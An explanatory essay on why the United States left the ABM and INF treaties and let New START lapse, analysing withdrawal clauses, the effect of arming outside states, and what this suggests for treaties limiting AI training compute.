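# When states outside an arms treaty arm: the ABM, INF and New START treaties, and what they suggest for AI agreements

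## Treaty limits, outside states and the right to withdraw

In an arms control treaty, states accept limits on the weapons they build, test or deploy. Several of the most important treaties of the nuclear age had only two members, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and New START, signed in 2010, capped long-range nuclear forces. None of the three remains in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

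American officials pointed to North Korean and Iranian missiles when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and to Chinese missiles before the INF Treaty and New START ended. They argued that a treaty between two states limits only those two, which have less reason to hold back as others arm. An agreement among a few leading states to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same argument, since other states could keep building and perhaps catch up.

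A *party* is a state that has joined a given treaty and must keep to its limits. An *outside state* has not joined, so the treaty does not limit what it may build.

### What the parties trade

In a two-sided arms treaty, each party gives up weapons it might like to have in return for the other's restraint. The ABM Treaty is a clear example. In its preamble, the two governments wrote that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). If one side builds a shield, the other builds more missiles to get through it, and the first then wants a bigger shield. Under Article I, each side gave up missile defence of its whole territory. Each could then count on its missiles reaching the other, and had less need to build more.

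The parties to an arms treaty need not give up equal numbers of weapons. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). A treaty can also give each side information about the other's forces. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave each the right to inspect the other's missile, submarine and air bases (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, "The World and Japan" Database).

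These limits apply to a party's own weapons, whichever state the weapons might be used against. An American shield against North Korean missiles was as illegal under the ABM Treaty as one against Russian missiles, and the INF Treaty applied to American missiles in Asia on the same terms as those in Germany. Each party therefore gave up some of its means of dealing with every other state, as well as some of its means of threatening its treaty partner. This disadvantage may be small when the treaty is signed, but it grows with an outside state's arsenal, and the partner's restraint does nothing to reduce it, so the treaty can become a bad bargain even if both parties comply.

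The parties can do a little about this inside the treaty. The ABM parties promised not to transfer the limited systems to other states, and the New START parties made a similar promise. These promises keep a party from arming an outside state but don't stop that state from building its own weapons. The ABM parties also set up a joint commission whose tasks included considering "possible changes in the strategic situation", agreed to review the treaty every five years, and could propose amendments at any time. Acting through any of these channels requires the partner's consent, and the partner may not feel threatened by the same outside state.

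How much an outside state's arsenal harms the parties to a treaty also depends on what they may still build. A *permitted substitute* is a weapon the treaty allows that can do the job of a banned one. The INF Treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, and the Congressional Research Service notes that opponents of the American exit argued these could cover the targets in both Europe and Asia. The ABM Treaty allowed much less. Article V banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences against long-range missiles, and after a 1974 protocol each party could have only one fixed site, with at most 100 interceptors.

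### The supreme-interests clause

Arms treaties usually allow withdrawal through what lawyers call a supreme-interests clause. Article XV of the ABM Treaty and, in almost the same words, Article XV of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* allow a party to withdraw if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty regulates have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give six months' notice and include a statement of those events. New START had the same clause with three months' notice. The *notice period* is the time between a party's announcement and its release from the treaty.

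The vague phrase "extraordinary events" comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), an American and a Russian who had both negotiated the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, traced the drafting in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The first British and American text named specific grounds for leaving, including a breach by another party and a nuclear explosion by a "State not a Party to this Treaty" that might endanger the withdrawing state's security. The most likely such state was China, which nobody expected to sign and which began testing above ground in 1964. The American negotiators thought that the Senate would not approve the treaty without such a right to withdraw.

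The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no wording that hinted at China. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, the American delegation's secret report of one session, records the argument. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, insisted that the grounds for withdrawal be nuclear explosions, and pointed out that such an explosion "could be set off by anyone outside the three". Gromyko answered that broader language would cover explosions anyway, and that everyone in the room would understand what it referred to. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter.

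The clause's drafters had an outside state's weapons in mind from the start, among other cases, but left them out of the text largely out of tact. The wording then passed into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and from there into the ABM Treaty. The drafters of 1968 added a duty to state reasons and required the withdrawing state to notify the UN Security Council as well. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005) points out that the ABM parties kept the statement of reasons but dropped the notice to the Security Council.

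The state that wants to leave is the first to judge whether events are extraordinary enough to justify it. The law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes Professor Schwelb, who conceded that each party interprets the clause for itself but held that it must decide in good faith. Good faith is hard to enforce. When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it cited an American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of international inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev think that neither reason came close to meeting the standard. The Security Council did not stop the withdrawal, in 1993 or when North Korea revived it in 2003. In a two-party treaty, the withdrawing state gives its reasons only to its partner. The American note of December 2001, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From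 the ABM Treaty* reprints, cited other states' missile programmes and did not accuse Russia of any violation. Bunn and Rhinelander, who are strict about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept that this exit was lawful.

The notice period gives the other side a chance to change the withdrawing party's mind. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules on treaties, a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. North Korea did so in 1993, one day before its three-month notice period ended. When the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty over what it called Russian cheating, an opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2019), written in the American government's voice, said the United States would consider revoking the notice if Russia returned to verifiable compliance.

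That works because the partner can remove the grievance. If the grievance is an outside state's arsenal, the partner can at most agree to loosen the limits or put pressure on the outside state, and the notice period mainly keeps the party bound while the outside state builds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, chose a notice period with this problem in mind. He imagines a treaty that caps training compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, and an outside state that has bought enough chips to reach the cap and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. A party that gives notice at once would then be free by the time its rival could start training.

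### Expiry and changed circumstances

A treaty can also expire. The ABM and INF treaties were of unlimited duration, but Article XIV of New START set a term of ten years, which the parties could extend by no more than five. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed, they extended it to 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A party that wants to leave an unlimited treaty has to act, give reasons in writing and take the blame, whereas a party to a fixed-term treaty can let it lapse by declining to negotiate, or by setting a condition for renewal that it knows the other side cannot meet. It does not have to cite extraordinary events, and an outside state's arsenal can influence the outcome without any government having to prove that the arsenal jeopardizes anything.

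Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on "fundamental change of circumstances", offers a possible way out of treaties that have no exit clause and, in principle, of the others too. Its conditions are strict, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980). The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent to the treaty, and the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state may not use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one either may begin a conciliation procedure. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes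 the rule as well established in customary law but usable only in exceptional circumstances.

An outside state's arsenal fits these conditions badly. Arms negotiators have foreseen that outside states might arm at least since Harriman and Gromyko argued over the problem in 1963. A party might still show that the outside state's weakness was an essential basis of its consent, especially if the preamble mentions it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because if a party promised to build no missiles of a certain range and China then builds a thousand of them, the party's duty becomes more burdensome but its extent stays the same.

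For AI, however, Finke considers an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties a likely case for Article 62. But anyone who drafts an AI treaty today will have read such warnings, including Finke's, and will struggle to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem. A government worried about outside states would do better to write a right to withdraw into the treaty than to rely on the general law. It could also ask for an adjustable limit, which the parties could exceed when an outside state's buildup requires it.

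The convention has a separate ground for cheating, called material breach, which means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. An outside state cannot breach a treaty it never joined, so a party can use this ground only against its partner.

### When leaving pays

With a supreme-interests clause the legal bar is low, and the harder matter is whether a party gains by leaving. A simple test makes the argument easier to check. Let R be the value to a party of its partner's restraint, which it loses on leaving. Let x be the number of weapons in the outside arsenal, and d the harm that each of them does if the party leaves it unanswered. Let s be the share of the need that permitted substitutes cover, from 0 (they are useless) to 1 (they do the whole job). Inside the treaty the party then suffers an unanswered harm of d·x·(1−s). Leaving pays when

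d·x·(1−s) > R,

or, solved for the size of the outside arsenal, when x > R / (d·(1−s)).

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the quantities are related. Suppose R = 10 and d = 0.01, in whatever unit the party uses to compare harms. If substitutes cover three quarters of the need, the threshold is 10 / (0.01 × 0.25) = 4,000 weapons. If they cover only a quarter, it falls to 10 / (0.01 × 0.75), or about 1,333. If the partner cheats, so that its remaining restraint is worth only 4, the threshold is 1,600 with substitutes covering three quarters of the need. The last two columns apply each case to an outside arsenal of 2,000 weapons.

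| Partner's restraint (R) | Share covered by substitutes (s) | Threshold (weapons) | Unanswered harm from 2,000 weapons | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 4,000 | 5 | No |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1,333 | 15 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1,600 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 533 | 15 | Yes |

An arsenal of 2,000 therefore justifies exit only when substitutes are poor or the partner has cheated. A politician who argues for leaving the treaty because an outside state has 2,000 missiles has supplied only x. He still needs to explain what the permitted weapons can do and what the partner would build once it was free of the treaty. If the partner is already cheating, the outside arsenal may matter less to his case than he suggests, since the same 2,000 weapons would not have been enough if the partner were complying. Good substitutes raise the threshold steeply, to 10,000 weapons at s = 0.9, and at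 s = 1 no outside arsenal is large enough.

The notice period also affects when a party must act. If the threshold is 4,000 weapons and the outside state adds 600 a year, a party with six months' notice has to announce its withdrawal at 3,700 to be free at 4,000. It may be tempted to leave early, based on a forecast. Forecasts of other countries' arsenals are often wrong, which is one more reason the right to revoke a notice matters.

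Nobody can measure R or d. A government that already dislikes a treaty will conclude that its partner's restraint is worth little, and the supreme-interests clause leaves that judgment to the government itself. The test also assumes that the weapons a party builds after leaving would work and that it would find somewhere to put them. The Congressional Research Service reports doubts about finding sites for INF-range missiles, because allies in Europe and Asia might refuse to host them.

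A larger omission is that x and R stay fixed when the party leaves. The outside state may answer the new weapons with more of its own. In the second row of the table, leaving removes a harm of 15 and causes a loss of 10, for a net gain of 5. If the outside state responds with 500 additional weapons that the party cannot counter, that gain disappears. The outside state might instead accept limits that it had refused while the treaty bound the party. That possibility gives some people a reason to favour leaving even when the calculation favours staying.

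The former partner will almost certainly react too. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases both states from any further duty to perform a two-party treaty once it ends, so a party that leaves because of a third country also frees a partner that may have done nothing wrong. The partner may then build more than the party assumed when it set the value of R. In the same example, if the lost restraint turns out to be worth 15 rather than 10, the party has gained nothing. In February 2019, within a week of the American announcement, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that his country would also be out of the INF Treaty in six months. The Moscow Times' *Russia Will Exit INF Nuclear Pact in 6 Months* (2019) reported this as part of a "symmetrical response".

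## The ABM Treaty: North Korean and Iranian missiles as grounds for withdrawal

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 without accusing Russia of cheating. It argued that other states were acquiring long-range missiles, that it needed a defence against them, and that the treaty prevented it from building one. Of the American withdrawals, this one relied most on the weapons of outside states, and the events of more than twenty years since then help in judging whether the argument was sound.

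### What the treaty banned

The small missile defence the United States planned conflicted with the treaty because of where its interceptors, the rockets that destroy incoming warheads, would stand and what they would protect. Their number was not a legal problem, because the treaty let each party deploy 100 and the United States has never had more than 44 of the kind it went on to build. Article III, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed interceptors only within 150 km of a party's capital or around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly more than 5,500 km. A 1974 protocol made each party choose one of the two. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976.

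The ban on territorial defence in Article I also covered any "base" for such a defence, and it applied whether a shield was meant to stop five missiles or five thousand. The negotiators drew the line there because large radars take years to build, while a party that already has them can turn a thin nationwide shield into a thick one fairly quickly by adding interceptors. For the same reason, Article VI required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.

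Alaska is a good place to intercept a North Korean missile headed for the United States, but the treaty barred a defense there because the state contains neither the capital nor an ICBM field. A North Dakota site would have struggled to protect Alaska and Hawaii, the first states a North Korean missile could reach. In *What we did*, the physicist Richard Garwin (1998) suggested putting interceptors on ships off the North Korean coast to hit a missile while its engines were still burning. Article V banned sea-based interceptors, and Article IX barred the parties from placing interceptors in allied countries.

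The treaty still allowed a good deal of missile defence work. It covered only defences against "strategic" missiles, so the United States could build any number of systems to protect its troops and allies from shorter-range ones. It also allowed development and testing of fixed, land-based interceptors at agreed test ranges, with up to fifteen launchers.

### The threat assessments of 1998 and 1999

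In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies judged, in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that no country besides the major nuclear powers would be able to strike the 48 contiguous states with a ballistic missile in the next fifteen years. According to Garwin, some members of Congress were unhappy with the estimate largely because it gave no reason to deploy a national missile defence at once. Congress created a nine-member commission to reassess the threat. The Republican leadership nominated six members and the Democratic leadership three, including Garwin. The chairman was Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who would soon hold the post again.

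The *Executive Summary* of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States (the Rumsfeld Commission), issued unanimously in July 1998, concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know that the decision had been made. The commission argued that the old Soviet and American timetables no longer applied because the new missile states could get foreign help, hide much of their work, and skip most testing, since they didn't need accurate or reliable weapons. North Korea had apparently flown its medium-range No Dong missile only once, in 1993, before deploying it. The commission thought that the larger Taepodong-2 could be flown within six months of a decision to test it and could reach Alaska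 and Hawaii.

The five years in the commission's warning ran from "a decision" to build an ICBM. Garwin stressed that the commission had not predicted an ICBM in five years, but had judged that North Korea and Iran could build one if they gave the work high priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help. He also pointed out that the commission had never considered whether a national missile defence was a sensible response, and he thought it was not. But the commission also wrote in its summary that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. A reader who put the two passages together would conclude that the five years had already begun. *Rumsfeld Reprise*, which Greg Thielmann wrote in 2003 after leaving the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that the report created this impression. The warning is also very hard to refute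 if the decision is secret, since nobody outside the country knows when the five years began.

Six weeks after the report, on 31 August 1998, North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. American intelligence agencies had expected a two-stage rocket, but it had a third stage. That stage failed, and the small satellite on board never reached orbit. Even so, the launch seemed to confirm that North Korea was moving fast and that the agencies could miss important developments.

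The agencies' next full estimate, published in summary as the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), gave a much more alarming forecast than the 1995 estimate. The analysts projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, as well as from Russia and China. Part of the change came from dating a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment. The analysts reasoned that a state might threaten others with a missile it had flown successfully once, and they acknowledged that the new definition moved the projected threats a few years earlier.

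They also wrote a great deal about what countries "could" do, and recorded that some analysts thought this gave implausible developments too much credence. For example, they stated near the top of the summary that North Korea could convert the Taepodong-1 rocket into an ICBM that would carry a light payload to the United States. Further down they explained that the structure protecting a warhead during re-entry would take up about two-thirds of that payload. The rest was probably too light for an early nuclear weapon, though enough for a chemical or biological one. Thielmann reports that critics called this imagined weapon the "golf ball of death".

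Opponents of withdrawal could also draw on the estimate. The analysts expected the total number of warheads aimed at the United States to fall steeply because Russia could not afford to keep its forces. They thought North Korea, Iran and Iraq would want ICBMs mainly for deterrence and pressure, and that a state could deliver a biological weapon more reliably by other means. They also judged that countries developing missiles would respond to American defences with larger forces and with decoys and other countermeasures to help warheads get through.

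Congress had already backed missile defence in the spring of 1999, when the Senate passed a bill by 97 to 3 and the House passed its own version by 317 to 105, according to the Heritage Foundation's *White House Steps Back from National Missile Defense*. The resulting *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* made it American policy to deploy a system to defend the national territory against limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". It also called for continued negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. The act did not mention the ABM Treaty, although Article I of the treaty forbade such a system.

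### Two attempts to change the treaty

President Clinton signed the act, but wrote in his *Statement on Signing the National Missile Defense Act of 1999* (Clinton, 1999) that no decision on deployment had been made, because the money still needed yearly approval. He would decide the following year, taking into account any amendments to the ABM Treaty that a defence would require. According to the Arms Control Association, his four criteria were the readiness of the technology, the maturity of the missile threat, the cost, and the effect on arms control.

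Clinton's negotiators asked Russia to accept a limited defence based in Alaska, and Russia refused. Its objection followed the treaty's own logic, since radars and interceptors able to cover all fifty states might one day be enlarged to blunt Russia's shrinking missile force. North Korea's missiles did not threaten Russia enough to justify that risk. In September 2000, after interceptors had missed in two of their first three attempts, Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor. *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says his administration had "tried in vain" to amend the treaty.

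The 2001 talks failed for a different reason. President Bush's officials wanted to end the treaty and, according to the magazine, had wanted to since they took office. Wade Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, reported Putin's claim that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only how to leave it jointly. Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary, said the United States had made a number of proposals, but conceded that it had spent most of the year seeking a basis on which both countries could withdraw together. Putin rejected a joint withdrawal.

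Nobody knows whether Putin would have accepted an amendment useful to the Americans. He may have been more flexible than in 2000 because the alternative was now an American exit. The United States did not find out, so the record of 2001 does not support the claim that Russian refusal forced it to leave. Some supporters of the exit had also made up their minds before the threat assessments appeared. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the foundation's study group recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, the same year the intelligence agencies forecast no new threat to the contiguous states for fifteen years.

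### The withdrawal note

On 13 December 2001 the American embassy delivered the formal notice of withdrawal that Article XV required. The notice went to Russia and to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had been part of the Soviet Union when it signed the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001) gives the full text.

The government named three "extraordinary events". Since 1972, "state and non-state entities" had acquired or sought nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some of these entities had recently shown that they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. A number of states were also developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones. The government concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

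The note does not name North Korea, Iran or any other outside state. The developments it lists had built up over 29 years, so they were more a trend than an event. Only the missile programmes clearly met the condition that the events be related to the treaty's subject, missile defence. The recent demonstration it mentions was presumably the attacks of September 11 or the anthrax letters that followed, neither of which involved a missile. The government wrote only that states "are developing" long-range missiles. In May 2001 North Korea had extended a voluntary halt to its flight tests until 2003, on condition that talks with the United States continued, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001).

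In the note, the administration presented Russia only as a friend and described the relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Good relations with Russia are not an extraordinary event, but they did matter to the decision. Under the exit test set out earlier, the administration was arguing that Russia's restraint had become worth less, because a friendly Russia was unlikely to use whatever it built.

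Boese reports that Senator Joseph Biden told journalists the day before the announcement that he doubted the threats met the treaty's standard. Biden added that the point would make a "nice legal argument" but was unlikely to stop the president.

### The case for leaving and the case against

In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) was more direct than his diplomats. He said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect people from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", using the American government's term for hostile states such as North Korea and Iran. He presented the treaty as a leftover from the Cold War, when each side was safe because each could destroy the other, and he saw no reason to keep that arrangement with a country that was no longer an enemy. When the withdrawal took effect six months later,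 Bush (2002) added in his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the treaty had also prevented cooperation with allies on missile defence. Article IX had done so for long-range defences.

An older argument against the treaty was that it had failed to curb offensive arms, as its preamble had hoped it would. The Soviet Union greatly enlarged its missile force after 1972. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had led to a larger Soviet offensive arsenal, and an analyst who said it spared Moscow an expensive contest in missile defense, where the Americans were ahead. If that is right, the United States gave up little by leaving. But the Soviet build-up doesn't show how many missiles Moscow would have built without the treaty, against growing American missile defenses, and a few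 judgments by officials and analysts are weak evidence on that question.

Robert Joseph, who worked on the withdrawal as a member of Bush's National Security Council staff, was still defending it ten years later at the Heritage Foundation's anniversary event. His host credited the decision with "significant progress on missile defense". A 2012 opinion article in The Washington Times made the point defenders have repeated most often, that critics had predicted disaster and "the sky didn't fall".

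Critics in 2001 objected first to the priority given to the missile threat. Senators Biden and Carl Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to American security. The State Department's intelligence bureau had told the Senate in February 2001 that only North Korea could threaten American territory with missiles in that decade, and only if it resumed missile tests. Putin went further, telling the Financial Times that neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were ever likely to have them.

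Biden and Levin also argued that the treaty did not yet stop any test that was needed. The administration's latest trial, which the treaty had allowed, gave them some support. PBS (2001) reported on the day of the announcement that it had intercepted a missile and was the most complicated trial so far. The treaty did restrict work on defences based on ships, aircraft, mobile launchers and in space, and on the Alaskan site. A government that wanted to explore all of those at once had a real complaint, though the critics could reply that none of them was close to ready.

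Garwin objected that the defence would not work. A country able to build an ICBM and a nuclear warhead could also enclose the warhead in a large balloon, which would inflate in space and hide the warhead's position from the interceptor. He calculated that a balloon 100 feet across might weigh about 30 kg. An attacker could instead release some twenty smaller balloons to use up the interceptors. A biological weapon could split into many small bomblets soon after the rocket stopped burning, before any interceptor could reach it. Garwin preferred to rely on the threat of retaliation, and he thought that any state that tested a multi-stage missile should expect to become a target. In terms of the exit test, he believed that the permitted substitutes were decent and the banned weapon was poor.

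Russian officials had warned earlier in 2001 that a unilateral US withdrawal could bring down more than thirty other agreements. When the United States announced its withdrawal, Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to defeat a missile defence. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement the same day and agreed with it. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, worried about the precedent and asked why other countries should keep their agreements if one did not. China said little. Two weeks before the announcement, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for preserving the treaty.

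### When the missiles came

By the summer of 2003, five years after the Rumsfeld Commission's warning, none of the new missile states had tested an ICBM, and Thielmann found that none had flown a missile even half the range of an ICBM. In 1999, analysts had thought North Korea would probably test the Taepodong-2 that year. It flew in July 2006 and failed less than a minute after launch. In December 2012 a North Korean three-stage rocket put a satellite into orbit. North Korea flew its first true ICBM, the Hwasong-14, in July 2017, disproving Putin's belief that no such state would ever have one. It has since tested larger ICBMs that could reach the whole of the United States.

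Iran, unlike North Korea, has no publicly known test of an ICBM, though it put its first satellite into orbit in 2009 and has a large force of shorter-range missiles. As late as May 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could have a militarily useful ICBM by 2035 if it decided to pursue one. That is about ten years, twice the Rumsfeld Commission's 1998 figure. The third country, Iraq, was no longer a candidate after the United States invaded it in 2003.

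One of the three predicted threats arrived in July 2017, nineteen years after the warning and fifteen years after the United States left the treaty. A rough calculation suggests that the United States could have left later. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a page of the Atomic Archive, notes that construction in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004, about 25 months after the treaty ended. With the six-month notice period added, the United States needed about 31 months from announcement to first interceptor. To be ready for July 2017, it could have given notice at the end of 2014, two years after North Korea's satellite had made the coming threat apparent.

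The administration's defenders can fairly reply that the third stage of North Korea's 1998 missile had surprised everyone, and that a government responsible for its citizens' safety may not want to count on two or three years' warning. The interceptors of 2004 also needed many more years of work before they were dependable. But the treaty allowed that kind of development for fixed, land-based interceptors, and a president could have continued it while the treaty still bound Russia. The missile forecasts justified preparing to withdraw, but they did not show that the United States had to do so in 2002.

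Delay would have been worth less if the treaty no longer benefited the United States much. The first years after withdrawal suggest that leaving did the country little immediate harm.

### What the United States built

The ground-based system reached its current total of 44 interceptors at the end of 2017, with 40 in Alaska and 4 in California. The Pentagon plans to add 20 of a new type. Leaving the treaty also made it legal to use ships against long-range missiles, and in November 2020 the Navy destroyed an ICBM-class target with an interceptor fired from a destroyer.

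Between October 1999 and December 2023, the ground-based interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts, not counting a 2007 test in which the target rocket failed. A real attack would be harder to stop, because the operators know roughly when and from where each test target will come, and the tests have included few of the decoys that Garwin described. Still, the test record is enough for a simple estimate of what the system can do.

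Suppose each interceptor has a 0.6 chance of hitting its warhead, independently of the others. If the defenders fire four interceptors at each warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so they stop each warhead about 97 per cent of the time. This looks useful against one or two North Korean missiles. With 44 interceptors, the defenders can fire at eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven is 0.974¹¹, or about 0.75. That leaves a one in four chance that a city is hit, and there are no interceptors left for a twelfth warhead.

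The weak assumption is that interceptors fail independently. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the next three, and a design fault affects every interceptor that shares it. Against an opponent with good countermeasures, the real chance of interception could be much lower than 97 per cent. Washington can't know how good North Korea's countermeasures are, so the defence might help in an emergency, but Washington could hardly rely on it when deciding whether to risk one.

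The 44 American interceptors would have fitted under the treaty's cap of 100. An amendment that moved the permitted site to Alaska and relaxed the ban on territorial defence would have covered nearly everything the United States built on land in the next two decades, though the four interceptors in California would have needed a second site. The obstacle was Russia's consent, which the United States stopped seeking in 2001.

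### Russia's answer

The first treaty lost after the American withdrawal was START II, signed in 1993, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Arms controllers dislike these missiles because one incoming warhead can destroy several, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. In June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, as Putin had hinted in December 2001. Russia gave the withdrawal as its reason, but START II was already in deep trouble. It had never entered into force, because the Russian parliament had made its approval in 2000 conditional on American acceptance of agreements supporting the ABM Treaty, which the Senate never took up. If the United States had continued to refuse those agreements, START II might have failed even without the withdrawal.

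The arms race that many feared did not follow in the first decade. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each country to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and New START later lowered the limit further. Russia did not carry out its threat against thirty other agreements. The writer in The Washington Times was right that disaster had not followed by 2012. But Russia's forces were ageing and it had little money, so it would probably have cut them with or without the treaty. The reductions show that the withdrawal did not prevent cooperation, but they can't show that it was harmless, especially in its effect on what Russia would build once it had the money.

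When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that the treaty would remain viable only if the United States did not expand or improve its missile defences. In March 2018, Putin presented new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and said Russia had developed them in response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty and the defences that followed. They included Sarmat, a heavy ICBM able to approach the United States over the South Pole, and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. Two others, the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik and the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, avoid ordinary missile defences altogether.

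There are good reasons to believe Putin in part. The weapons suit the purpose he described, since each can evade a defence designed for warheads on a predictable path over the Arctic. But Soviet engineers began work on gliders like Avangard in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force, in response to President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Sarmat replaced a Soviet missile that was wearing out. Putin also spoke less than three weeks before a presidential election, and in 2001 he had assured Russians that their missiles could already overcome any defence. The 44 American interceptors, which might stop about a dozen warheads, did not threaten a Russian force of roughly 1,500.

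Russian planners could reasonably fear that the American defence no longer had an upper limit. A country that designs a missile expects to keep it for thirty years or longer and has to guess what defences it will face at the end of that time. While the ABM Treaty was in force, Russia could plan for at most 100 interceptors at a known site. After 2002 it had no such limit to plan around, and a few strange weapons were a form of insurance. It is fair to blame the American withdrawal for adding to the demand for these weapons and removing a reason not to build them, although it doesn't explain the whole programme.

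### China's build-up and Golden Dome

China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, but the treaty protected it. The National Intelligence Council counted only about 20 Chinese ICBMs in 1999. Forty-four interceptors could seriously weaken a slow-reacting force of about that size, particularly if an American first strike had already destroyed some of the missiles on the ground. China therefore had a better reason than Russia to worry about a shield designed to stop North Korean missiles. In 2001 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, dismissed fears of an arms race with either country and said the defences were aimed at neither Moscow nor Beijing. American officials told their Chinese counterparts the same in briefings.

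The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, about three times its estimate for 2020, and in 2021 researchers found some 300 new missile silos in the Chinese desert on satellite photographs. Chinese officials have objected to American missile defence for decades, and in a joint statement of May 2025 China and Russia called the latest American plan deeply destabilizing. Beijing has not published an account of why its forces are growing. It says that it keeps them at the minimum level its security requires. That is consistent with the view that larger American missile defences raise the minimum, but doesn't prove it.

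The timing of China's buildup makes it doubtful that the American withdrawal simply caused it. China was modernizing before the withdrawal. It first tested its mobile DF-31 ICBM in August 1999, and American analysts that year already expected it to have tens of missiles able to reach the United States by 2015. The steep growth began about two decades after the withdrawal, when the number of American interceptors had been constant for several years. A worsening rivalry over Taiwan and improvements in American conventional weapons, which can also threaten silos, are likely causes too. Missile defence probably contributed, as the 1999 analysts predicted that missile states would respond with larger forces, but how much is unknown. Biden and Levin's forecast of an arms race in Asia has come true, but no one has been able to show that they were right about the reason.

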